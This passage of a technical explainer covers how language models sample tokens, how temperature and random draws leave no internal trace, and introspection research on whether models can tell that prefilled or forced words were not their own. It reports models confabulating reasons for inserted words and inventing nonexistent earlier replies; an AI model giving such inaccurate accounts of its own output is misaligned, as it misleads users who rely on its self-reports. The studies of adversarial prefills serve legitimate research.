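A different model that takes over the conversation cannot use the first model's keys and values, because they only work with the weights that produced them. At the position before "water", the new model computes its own probabilities for the next token. If the two models are closely related, these may be a good estimate of the first model's probabilities, but the new model can't determine how good.

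A conversation can switch models without the user asking. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a developer guide with the same title as the help article, mentions routers, which choose a model for each request, and fallbacks, which pass a request to another model after a refusal. No permitted fallback model can read the reasoning of the model that refused. OpenAI lets a more capable model in the same family use earlier reasoning, but removes the reasoning when the conversation moves to a less capable model or another family. So when a user asks "Why did you say that?", the question may go to a model that didn't produce the word and has none of the reasoning behind it. The loss is not always permanent. If the conversation returns to the first model and the developer has kept everything, the reasoning becomes available again and the software can recompute the original activations.

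Pasting the answer into a new chat removes more. If a user opens a new conversation, types "You wrote: water" and asks why, the model no longer has the system prompt, the request or the position at which a model predicted the word. If the user has chosen the same model, it still has the same weights, so it can guess what the request was and what it would usually answer. Pasting a longer text preserves more of the causes. In a poem, for example, each word still follows the earlier words that helped make it likely.

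### Reading a poem again under another prompt

Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured how much a model's predictions for its own text change when the text follows a different prompt. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems of up to 100 tokens about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, using the prompt "Please write a poem about", and recorded the probability of each sampled token. Then they ran the same tokens through the model after a different prompt and recorded the probabilities again. Some of the new prompts also asked for a poem. Others presented the poem and asked for a rating or an opinion, but the researchers did not let the model answer, because they wanted to measure its predictions and not its ability to talk about them.

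The experiment covered every combination of four writing prompts and three rating prompts. The distance in the table is the average difference between a token's two probabilities, so 0.010 means one percentage point. The first row follows from the equivalence of cache and recomputation and was not part of the experiment.

| Prompt for the second reading | Average distance | Correlation with the original probabilities |
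|---|---|---|
| The same writing prompt | 0, apart from rounding | 1, apart from rounding |
| A close paraphrase of it | 0.010–0.011 | 0.996–0.998 |
| A more different writing prompt | 0.019–0.024 | 0.988–0.992 |
| A rating prompt | 0.028–0.040 | 0.973–0.982 |

Every rating prompt changed the probabilities more than any writing prompt did, by a factor of about 1.8 on average. The result held in four other models of similar size, with factors between 1.5 and 2.1. Marklová and colleagues interpret it as a counterpart to the human difference between producing and perceiving language.

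For a model that has to explain an old answer, the high correlations matter as much as the distances. Even when it reads the poem as a critic, it assigns high and low probabilities to mostly the same words as when it wrote the poem. A shift of three or four percentage points hardly matters for a word with a probability of 0.70, but it could nearly double the probability of a word like "water" at 0.05 or reduce it to almost zero. The averages don't show how often unlikely words shifted that much, and Marklová and colleagues leave open how meaningful differences of this size are. They also measured only the final probability of one token at each position, and the activations behind it may have changed more.

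The prompt influenced the start of the poem most. For the first pair of prompts, the curve fitted to the distances falls from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth, as the poem's own words increasingly determine what comes next. The decline varied between prompts, and in Gemma and Qwen models the rating prompt still had a clearly larger effect at the end. All the rating prompts also named the poem's subject, which a user who pastes a text into a new chat might not do. A one-word answer such as "Water." would probably be affected most by the move, because it has no earlier words of its own to make up for the missing request.

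## Why the random draw leaves no record beyond the chosen token

Rebuilding the cache from a full transcript cannot restore the draw that selected "water", because the original cache never contained it.

### How a number becomes a word

Hydari and Iqbal describe sampling as a lookup on the line from 0 to 1. The software gives each token a stretch of the line as long as the token's probability. In the drink example, tea gets the stretch from 0 to 0.70, coffee from 0.70 to 0.95, and water from 0.95 to 1. A generator supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the software selects the token whose stretch contains it, so a draw of 0.97 gives water.

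The number 0.97 has no meaning of its own, because the same draw would have given tea if the software had listed the drinks in the opposite order. The generator is usually pseudo-random, meaning it calculates its numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. FlashInfer, a code library for running language models, has a sampling function with a mode that uses this kind of lookup. The calling program can supply the seed along with the network's scores.

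The software applies the temperature, T, just before the lookup:

probability(i) = exp(score(i) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(score(k) ÷ T), over all tokens k

This is equivalent to raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities. The values for tea, coffee and water become 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, and dividing by their total of 0.555 gives about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005. At a temperature of 2, it means taking square roots before rescaling.

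| Temperature | Tea | Coffee | Water | Result of a 0.97 draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.005 | Coffee |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Water |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | Water |

Rules for discarding unlikely tokens act at the same stage. A top-p setting of 0.9 keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities total at least 0.9. Here it would keep tea and coffee, rescale them to 0.74 and 0.26, and make water impossible. The network has finished its computation by this point, so its activations contain neither the temperature nor the top-p setting.

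### Why no later position can read the draw

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, treats the random number as an input from outside the model. Sampling is then an ordinary function that always gives the same result for the same inputs:

token(t) = Sample(probabilities(t), draw(t))

The network is a function too:

activations up to position t = Network(token(1), …, token(t); weights)

The draw is an input to the first function but not to the second.

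Two runs of the drink conversation might have draws of 0.96 and 0.99. Both draws select "water", so both contexts contain the same tokens, and the network computes the same activations and next-token probabilities from them. If the later draws also match, every later activation and token is the same in both runs, including the model's explanation of why it said "water". Nothing the model computes can therefore distinguish a draw of 0.96 from one of 0.99. Earlier activations contain no information about the draw either, because the network computed them before it took place.

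If the generator's numbers are independent of each other, the conversation reveals at most the range in which a draw fell. Someone who knows the three probabilities and sees "water" can conclude that the draw was between 0.95 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. A later position in the model cannot be that precise, because it can read a leaning towards tea but not the probabilities.

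The argument also holds for samplers that do not use the lookup. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a sampler that generates a separate random number for every token, adds it to the token's score and selects the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are Gumbel noise, each token is selected with exactly its assigned probability. For water to be selected, its random number had to exceed tea's by at least 2.64 and coffee's by at least 1.61, the natural logarithms of 14 and 5. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains, seeing the token rules out only the noise values that would not have produced it. Because the original values are gone, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes how to sample new ones from those that remain possible.

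The transcript also does not determine what the reply would have been at another temperature. Suppose the sampler chose "water" at temperature 1, and the same randomness is reused at 0.5. The lookup would give "coffee" for 91% of the draws that could have produced "water", and never "tea". Gumbel noise would give "tea" in 87% of cases. Each drink has the same probability under both samplers at any given temperature, so no number of ordinary replies would show which one the software used.

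The draw can still have lasting effects. In Hydari and Iqbal's main example, a customer support agent has a probability of 0.64 of looking up an order and 0.20 of escalating the case to a human. If the draw selects escalation, a person may have to handle the case, and everything the agent does next will build on that decision. But all of these effects come from the words in the context. The agent could get more direct information about the draw only if the software wrote the random number, or something computed from it, into a later input.

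### How much the draw decided

Every sampled token in a reply comes from a random draw, including the ordinary words, though some choices depend on the draw more than others. The software draws "tea" in the same way as "water", and a draw of 0.80 would have produced "coffee" instead of "tea".

Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, measures this. In base 2, its unit is the bit, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has a surprisal of one bit. Tea has a surprisal of 0.5 bits, coffee 2 bits and water 4.3 bits, so getting water was slightly less likely than correctly guessing four coin tosses in a row. A token with a probability of 0.999, such as the last part of a long word, has a surprisal of about 0.001 bits, and almost any draw would have produced it.

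Surprisal depends on both the network and the temperature. The word "water" would have had a surprisal of 7.8 bits at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.8 bits at a temperature of 2. Even a model with perfect access to its own logits couldn't determine how much the draw had decided, because it has no access to the temperature. Later activations may reflect that a word was unlikely, but this is information about the network's prediction, not about the draw.

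Surprisal also measures how much a token reveals about its draw. At 4.3 bits, "water" narrows the draw to a twentieth of the line. Over a long reply this information adds up, which creates a theoretical exception to the limit on what anyone can recover. A pseudo-random generator's numbers all come from one seed, so they are not truly independent. Somebody who knew the generator, the settings and the exact probabilities could try seeds until one reproduced the whole reply. A 32-bit seed has about four billion possible values. If every word were as uncertain as the drink, with an average surprisal of 1.1 bits, forty words would usually be enough to identify the right seed.

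The seed would then give the exact draw behind "water". However, the search has to be run by an outside program that can rerun the network and the sampler, so it doesn't give the model another way to read the draw. If a service logged its seeds, no search would be needed.

### When there is no draw

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero. Software normally treats this setting as a request for greedy decoding, as Hydari and Iqbal note, so the model answers "tea" every time. Tea's higher score then fully explains why the model chose it over coffee.

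Sometimes the user wants randomness. Simmons considers a model that responds to "flip a coin" with "Heads" at a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" at 0.49. Sampling makes the model a nearly fair coin, but greedy decoding from the same probabilities would produce "Heads" every time.

Greedy decoding does not guarantee identical replies in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies shared the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

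The replies differed because the number of requests in a batch, which depended on how busy the server was, affected the rounding. When Thinking Machines used code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. So when a user got "New York City" rather than a different reply, the reason was probably the number of other people using the server at that moment.

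Unlike a random draw, the rounding changes the activations, so the original cache contains a trace of it. To use that trace, a model would have to detect tiny numerical differences without the other version to compare them with.

Many users cannot turn off the random draw. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the temperature for that model, released in June 2026, must be 1.0 or unset. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) requested temperature 0 from every model it tested, but some rejected the setting and three were known to ignore it. A further 25 models did not accept a seed. Users of such models can't remove the randomness to see which token the network gave the highest probability, and often can't repeat a draw.

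### How a nearly impossible token appears

A real vocabulary is much larger than the three drinks in the example. It has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and almost all of them have some probability at every step. Suppose 50,000 of them would make no sense in the current sentence, and each has a probability of one in ten million. Together they have a probability of 0.5%. If this held at every step, a text of 10,000 tokens would contain about 50 such tokens, each with a surprisal of about 23 bits. Nobody could predict which ones would appear, but some almost certainly would.

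Temperature affects this tail of unlikely tokens much more than it affects the three drinks. Suppose tea, coffee and water share the remaining 99.5% in the same proportions as before. At a temperature of 0.5, the tail's total probability falls to about one in a billion. At 2, it rises to 91%, and most of the output would be nonsense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes that a lower temperature improves the quality of text but makes it less diverse. The paper introduced top-p sampling to cut off the tail, and a top-p setting of 0.99 would remove the entire 0.5% tail in this example.

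*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes such accidents in a reasoning model from Zyphra. While working through a problem, the model occasionally produced a seemingly random token. In one example, it was counting brackets and wrote "Then outer parentheses", then a stray Chinese character, then "might not be needed". In five of the seven cases the report lists, the stray token was a single character from a script unrelated to the problem. In the other two, it was a vocabulary entry reserved for future use. The model mostly continued as if the stray tokens were not there.

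To find these tokens automatically, Washbourne and colleagues looked for rare vocabulary entries whose probability was well below what it would be if all tokens were equally likely. For this model's vocabulary of 262,272 tokens, the cutoff was about one in two million. They also recorded the three most probable tokens at each step. The most probable token would have continued the sentence sensibly, and in four of the seven cases it was "the". The top three typically had a combined probability of about 0.7, leaving about 0.3 for the rest of the vocabulary. Washbourne and colleagues conclude that the stray token was just one of many very unlikely tokens the draw could have selected.

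They also tried min-p sampling, which removes extremely improbable tokens before the draw. In their worst test version of the model, it reduced the share of replies with a flagged token from 19.9% to 0.1%. The remedy works, but this adds little support for their explanation. The threshold was one in 100,000, so min-p would remove nearly every token improbable enough for the detector to flag, whatever had caused it. The sensible alternatives at the top of the distribution are better evidence. So is the model's quick recovery, because a fault in the cache would probably have continued to disturb the text.

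If the network strongly favoured "the" but the draw landed on a Chinese character, there is hardly anything beyond chance to explain why that character appeared instead of "the". Any reason the model gave for choosing it would almost certainly be a confabulation.

Training can make a strange token more likely in later conversations because a random draw once selected it. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many solutions, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in successful ones more likely. Washbourne and colleagues found that training probably reinforces stray tokens this way, because some successful solutions contain them. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) describes the same problem in a widely used training method, where sampling from the full vocabulary lets implausible tokens into solutions that still reach the correct answer. But the draw affects the weights only through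 the token it selected, and the weights don't record that the token was an accident.

An improbable word usually still makes sense. "Water" is a good answer to "Name a drink", and nothing about the word shows that its probability was only 0.05.

### What a text reveals about its temperature

Temperature affects the choice of every token in a reply, so it can be estimated from a long text even though no activation contains it. In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) runs a text through a model and uses the model's token scores to find the temperature that makes the text most probable. At that temperature, the scores of the actual tokens add up to the total expected from sampling.

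One word is far too little text for this method. If the text is just "Water", the estimate has no upper limit, because water has the lowest score of the three drinks and becomes more likely as the temperature rises. The word is more useful if the possible settings are known. If an operator used temperatures of 0.5 and 2 equally often, "water" would favour 2 by about 32 to 1. If the two settings were 1 and 2 instead, it would favour 2 by less than 3 to 1. So the guess that "my temperature is probably high, since water is an unusual pick" could be reasonable or weak, depending on which settings were likely beforehand.

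Mikhaylovskiy tested the method on 200-token texts from small and medium-sized open models, at temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4. When the model that wrote the text also scored it, the estimate was usually close to the true temperature. The method failed at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and was also inaccurate at high ones, for reasons Mikhaylovskiy could not explain. Scoring with a different model worked well for some pairs, mostly within the same family, and hardly at all for others. For example, estimates from a small Gemma model showed little or no relation to the temperature of Qwen3-14B.

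The method also gives a temperature to texts that no sampler produced. With scores from Qwen3-14B, the average was 1.10 for a collection of jokes, 1.06 for Wikipedia articles and 0.92 for Python code. An unusual style can therefore look like a slightly higher temperature, which makes it harder to judge the temperature by reading a text. A model asked about its own temperature has to judge it in much the same way, since later positions can't read the final scores that Mikhaylovskiy's calculation needs.

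When Comșa and Shanahan simply asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one and sometimes confused the term with body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model with a temperature setting. At a temperature of 0.5, it correctly answered "relatively low" and referred to its "recent responses", although the request was a single message with no earlier replies. At 1.5, it produced muddled text without an estimate.

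Comșa and Shanahan asked the model only afterwards to write a sentence about elephants first and judge the temperature from that sentence. This produced the correct judgements that they present as minimal introspection. They say that the judgements were not always correct and that they chose the examples to clarify a concept, not to measure accuracy.

Song and colleagues measured how accurately models judge their own temperature. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft). The model then had to judge whether its temperature was high or low. The researchers ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 replies per model.

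The requested style almost completely determined the answer. The subject mattered less, but three of the four models answered "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

In the second experiment, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of up to 0.5 or at least 1.5. They showed each sentence to all four models, along with the style and subject the prompt had asked for. They then compared the writer's original judgement, a new one by the same model, and one by a different model, and found that none was more accurate than guessing.

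The design of the experiment partly explains the low accuracy. Half of the settings were low and half were high, so a model that always answers "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one is right half the time in both cases. Accuracy on these two thirds of the prompts therefore tended towards 50%, and only the neutral prompts left much room for a better result. Neutral prompts and longer texts would test Comșa and Shanahan's idea more fairly, and Mikhaylovskiy's results suggest that such texts would contain enough information.

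Even that test could not show privileged access to the temperature. The setting acts on the scores after the last layer, so later positions get evidence of it only through the tokens, which an outside reader can also see. For the same reason, Song and colleagues' negative result does not show that models lack access to their earlier activations.

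## How a model can notice that a token was not what it had predicted

When a model favours "tea" as the next word but sampling selects "water", the random draw leaves no record, but the activations at the position before the word still encode the preference for "tea". Later positions can access both those activations and the word "water", so the model may be able to detect the mismatch. This could explain replies such as "Sorry, I didn't mean to say that." Researchers have tested this by forcing words into models' replies, and some models do seem to use their earlier activations. However, a mismatch shows only that the word was unexpected, not how it got there.

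### Two routes to "I did not mean that"

Suppose a developer prefills "Bread" as the model's answer to "Name a drink", and the user asks whether the model meant to say that. The model could arrive at "no" by rereading the request, working out what it would have answered, and finding that bread is an unlikely answer. It could also compare "Bread" with the prediction the network computed just before that word, which later positions can still partly read through the cache. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats these two methods as the ends of a spectrum, because a model could also read any state between the bare words of the request and a nearly finished prediction.

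In an ordinary conversation, both routes should lead to the same answer, because recomputing the stored prediction from the same text and weights should give roughly the same result. Recomputing takes more work, though. The model has to work out its earlier prediction again while also computing the current one, and it may not have enough layers for this unless it writes down some intermediate steps. Comparing takes less work because the model only has to look up something the network has already computed.

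Whether a disavowal counts as introspection also depends on how the model arrives at it. Another model, or a person, could reread the request and see that bread isn't a drink. Under Song and colleagues' definition, recomputing therefore gives the model an advantage only if outsiders can't easily guess what it would have answered. Comparing the token with the earlier prediction uses a state that doesn't appear in the transcript.

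A model might also deny having written a text because the text reads like someone else's writing, without using any prediction. Experiments with one-word replies mostly avoid this complication, because a single word has hardly any style.

To find out which route a model takes, an experimenter has to make the stored states conflict with the text. This doesn't happen in normal use, but concept injection can cause it.

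### Attention heads that check for a match

To compare two things, a network needs some part that can tell whether they fit together. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found such parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying how it checks simple facts. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, yes or no, certain attention heads tested directly whether "yellow" goes with "banana". The researchers had expected the network to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

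In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, training has shaped the queries and keys to match when their contents agree. A query from "yellow" and a key from "banana" give a high score, so the head attends to "banana" and adds a signal for "plausible property" to the residual stream at "yellow". Discordance heads match when the contents disagree, so if the question contains "red", they attend to "banana" and add a signal for a false statement. Later layers turn these signals into "yes" or "no".

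To confirm this account, the researchers changed only the queries of these heads, weakening "yellow" and strengthening "red". The text still contained "yellow", but the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of just one head could change the answer. Turning a no into a yes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because several concordance heads each check a different aspect and a statement has to pass every check. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", so they are not limited to colours, but it is not yet known how many kinds of agreement they can check.

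Lindsey suggests that concordance heads could also detect a word forced into the reply. The query would come from that word, and the key from the prediction stored before it. If the prediction favored tea but the word is "bread", the query and key would not match, and the network could detect that something is wrong.

A concordance head would ease the shortage of layers, which left the four-layer model with almost no computation for comparing tea with water and putting the result into words. The head reads and compares in a single attention step, without having to identify tea. Its query can be computed immediately because the word "water" is in the stream from the start. A model might therefore be able to report that a word was unexpected even when it could not report what it had expected instead.

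However, a match is a much coarser measure than a probability. To compute the surprisal of "water", the network would have to compare it with every other token, as it does in its final scoring step. The dot product in an attention head only measures how well one word fits one stored state. "Water" is a common drink, so it fits quite well with a state that leans towards tea and coffee. A concordance head might register it as a match despite its probability of 0.05, and register a mismatch only for "bread". Kamath and colleagues traced these heads in questions about facts, but nobody has yet traced them when a model's output disowns a word, so Lindsey's suggestion is still a hypothesis.

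### A forced word and an injected concept

In the main experiment on this question, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey forced the reply to be a random, unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then tried to change this verdict without changing the text. Lindsey made a vector for "bread" by recording the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Because the model was about to talk about bread, the vector should resemble the state of a network that is likely to say that word. Lindsey added it to the activations at the positions of the sentence, before the forced reply. If the model relied only on the words in the transcript, this should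 have made no difference.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports results for 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged how often the replies described the word as accidental or unintended. The paper calls this frequency the apology rate.

| Injected concept | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The model usually apologises |
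| The forced word | On the sentence, before the forced word | The model apologises much less often |
| A random other word | On the sentence, before the forced word | No comparable drop in apologies |
| The forced word | On the question that follows | No comparable drop in apologies |

When a model accepted the forced word, it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one published example from Claude Opus 4.1, the reason was plausible and the model stood by it. In the "bread" example, the explanation was so strained that the model then took it back. Lindsey counted this reply as an acceptance because the model began by claiming that the word was intentional, so not every reply in the count was a firm acceptance.

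The injection worked only within a certain range of layers, and for Opus 4.1 it worked best slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer about two thirds of the way through, where Opus 4.1 was best at noticing injected thoughts, had no effect. Lindsey concludes that models use different mechanisms for the two tasks. The location also suggests that the model compares the token with a state from around the middle of the network, which would represent the idea of bread rather than a probability for the token. If the model instead used a nearly finished prediction from the last layers, an injection two thirds of the way through should have influenced that prediction too.

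Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and some variants that Anthropic had trained to refuse less. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and weaker in many others. The models also differ in many ways in their training, so capability may not explain why the effect was stronger in some than in others.

### What the injection does and does not establish

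The transcript was identical with and without the injection, so a model that judged the forced word from the visible text alone could not have changed its verdict. Lindsey also checked that the models could still copy the sentence correctly, to make sure the injection had not replaced it. The activations before a word therefore influence whether some models later claim to have meant it.

It is less clear whether these activations were a stored prediction. Lindsey injected the concept across the whole sentence, so a model that recomputed which word the sentence suggests would also find traces of bread if it used the sentence's middle-layer activations. This would be a mixture of the two routes. The experiment rules out only the extreme case in which the model recomputes the prediction from the words alone.

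The blogger kindgracekind objects that an injected state might affect the later report directly, and so reveal little about how models normally detect a forced word. If any trace of bread near the report were enough to make the model accept the word, injecting the concept on the follow-up question should have worked too, but it didn't. This only partly answers the objection, because a concept injected into the sentence is still in the cache when the model writes its report.

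kindgracekind proposes tests that leave the network's internals alone, such as adding some text in front of a finished conversation and checking whether detection gets worse. This probably wouldn't separate the two routes either. When the software processes the longer text, it also recomputes the prediction before each word, so the stored prediction and the word would fit together about as well as before.

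The result is limited evidence about ordinary sampling, because the forced words were random and unrelated to the sentence, whereas the sampler usually selects words that make sense. A model that calls "bread" an accident may not say the same of a more sensible word like "water". The experiment also can't show that models distinguish a forced word from a sampled one, because the same word leaves the same activations either way. If the sampler had selected "bread", the model would have been just as likely to call it an accident.

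When models accepted the forced word, they claimed to have meant a word that Lindsey had chosen, and they did so because of a state that Lindsey had implanted. The claim was grounded in that state, since it would probably have been different without the injection, but the state had not caused the word. "I meant to say that" reflected the agreement between the state and the word, and a comparison can detect only that agreement, not whether one caused the other.

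### The same question put to other models

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked open models Lindsey's question word for word. In one test, they forced each reply to begin with harmless text on an unrelated topic, such as photosynthesis or the printing press. They took this text from the model's own answers to other questions, so it matched the model's style. The table shows how often each model claimed that its reply was intended.

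| Model | Reply without interference | Reply with a forced, unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.2% | 41.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.5% | 14.2% |

The Qwen models claimed the unrelated text as often as their own, although a sudden passage about photosynthesis must have been extremely improbable. The Gemma models claimed it much less often, but they also disowned more than half of their unaltered replies, which may partly be because the requests came from safety tests. A single "that was an accident" from a model that disowns so many of its own replies is weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

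The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the three largest Qwen models almost always answered no, with or without interference. The states stored before the question are the same however it is worded, so much of the answer must depend on how the model interprets the question.

### A surprise signal that the verdict does not use

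The Qwen results could mean that these models had no internal sign that the text was unexpected, or that they had one and didn't use it in their answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a case of the second kind in Llama-3.1-70B.

One study grouped the activations at layer 21 of 80 by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, then averaged each group. The averages formed an ordered curve from low to high surprisal, so the network represents roughly how unexpected the latest token was. At this layer, a position can read only the first 20 layers of the position before it, where the prediction is far from finished. The signal must therefore come from an early version of the prediction or from a new estimate made from the text.

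The signal affects what the model writes next. When Asvin G. and Lindsey pushed the activations towards the high end of the curve, the next-token distribution became more spread out, and pushing towards the low end made it narrower. They measured the spread by entropy, the average surprisal of a token drawn from the distribution. For the three drinks, the entropy is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 4.3, or about 1.1 bits.

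They also measured how real tokens change the entropy. If H is the entropy before a token, S the token's surprisal and H′ the entropy after it, the results roughly follow a straight line:

(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β

The fraction (S − H) ÷ H is about 3 for "water" and −0.5 for "tea", so the model should be less certain about how to continue after "water" than after "tea". The slope a was similar in all the settings tested. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative in the chat format, where the model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

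Asvin G. and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses this signal when it has to report a prefill. They told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to answer a question and then say whether they had. The questions came in pairs, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis", each followed by a request to explain what makes the subject interesting. Llama tends to pick the same few subjects when it has a free choice, so an opening about haggis usually conflicts with what it would have written.

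The two questions in a pair had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could replace the keys and values of one with those of the other after the model had written its answer. They did this in both directions:

- In the first, the model answered "Think of a food" freely and correctly reported no prefill. With the keys and values of "Describe haggis" in place of the original ones, it reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight pairs, though not at every point at which they tried the swap.
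- In the second, they prefilled the answer to "Think of a food" with an opening about haggis. In the five pairs where the model reliably noticed this, it gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap still worked when the researchers made it just before the model began to analyse its answer. This left the activations at the answer unchanged, so the model must have made the comparison when it had to judge the answer, not when it first processed the text.

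Finally, they split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder had the full effect. The network thus has a signal for unexpected tokens that influences its writing, but the verdict on whether someone had tampered with the answer did not come from that signal.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the result as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. But the swap can't separate the two routes, because it replaces the stored question along with any intention. A model that only reread its cache would find the question "Describe haggis" followed by an answer about a different food, and could detect the mismatch without a stored intention.

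### Unlikely or inserted

Even a perfect measure of how surprising a token was would not identify where the token came from. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report a related limit in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, finding that models can detect an anomaly when a concept is injected without reliably identifying the concept. When a word is unexpected, the model has access to the word itself but has to infer whether a person inserted it or the sampler happened to select it.

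Suppose that one reply in a hundred contains an inserted word, and that a person who inserts a drink chooses tea, coffee or water with equal probability. The chance that the sampler selects "water" is still 0.05. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that someone inserted the word:

P(inserted, given "water") = (0.01 × 1/3) ÷ (0.01 × 1/3 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.06

Seeing "water" raises the probability of an insertion from 1% to about 6%, which leaves a 94% chance that the word came from the sampler. A model that always attributed such a word to someone else would therefore usually be wrong.

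The answer depends heavily on things that the activations before "water" do not contain:

| Situation | Chance that the sampler selects "water" | Probability of an insertion |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.05 | 6% |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.0045 | 43% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100% |
| Half of all replies contain an inserted word | 0.05 | 87% |

The network's prediction is the same in every row. Greedy decoding would rule out "water" as the model's own choice, but the model has no access to the decoding setting. Later positions also can't read the exact probability of 0.05. The last row corresponds to the prompt that Asvin G. and Lindsey used. They told the model that half of its answers would begin with someone else's words, which gave it good grounds for inferring that an unexpected opening wasn't its own.

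The probability that a word was inserted depends on how likely the word is under insertion compared with sampling, so a higher surprisal doesn't always raise it. A stray token, like the Chinese character that appeared in the middle of a sentence about brackets, can have a sampling probability of one in ten million. But a person would hardly ever insert such a character either. If insertion is just as unlikely to produce it, the probability of an insertion stays at 1%, however surprising the character is. For "bread", suppose the sampler would select it once in a million replies and an experimenter picks the word to insert at random from a list of 10,000. The probability of an insertion then rises from 1% to about 50%.

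In the prefill experiment, Lindsey's question allows only two answers, that the model meant the word or that the word was an accident. "Accident" describes both a word forced into the model's output and an unlikely word the model sampled by chance, so the model can answer correctly without telling the two apart.

Longer insertions are easier to detect because each word adds evidence. If the person who inserted a passage was on average 1.5 times as likely as the model to write each word, 25 words multiply the odds that the passage was inserted by about 25,000.

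### What models go by in longer texts

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models disown longer insertions. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as coffee or tea, and asked each one in seven different wordings. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. They then inserted one of three kinds of text, arguing for or against the model's usual answer: the beginning of some written reasoning, about the first 25 words of the answer, or a complete earlier answer. The model then had to say, without reasoning, whether all of its earlier text was its own.

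Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that went against its preference, depending on their position. It never denied writing a reply that was its own. Most of the other models also had false-positive rates at or near zero, and the highest was 7.9%, for Gemini 3 Flash on written reasoning. But four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3, detected almost no insertions, so their low false-positive rates show only that they nearly always claimed the text as their own.

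These rates depend on what the model is told and how long it can reason before answering. The standard question explained that someone might have inserted text. When Wang and colleagues left this out and just asked whether the model had written every word, Opus 4.5 did worse in every condition. A warning at the start of the conversation raised its detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points, but also led to some more false positives. We would expect both effects from Bayes' rule, because a warning raises the prior probability of an insertion. Letting the model reason before answering also helped considerably.

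To find out whether the models were responding to style or opinion, Wang and colleagues varied the two separately. Each model first wrote its own insertions, arguing for an assigned answer. Other models then reworded these texts without changing the argument. For Opus 4.5, the rewording multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by 4.7, which would raise a detection rate of 10% to about 34%. An opinion that contradicted the model's preference multiplied the odds by only 1.7, which would raise the same rate to 16%. Style also had the stronger influence in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. In Gemini 3 Flash, rewording had no measurable effect, while a contrary opinion multiplied the odds by 3.7.

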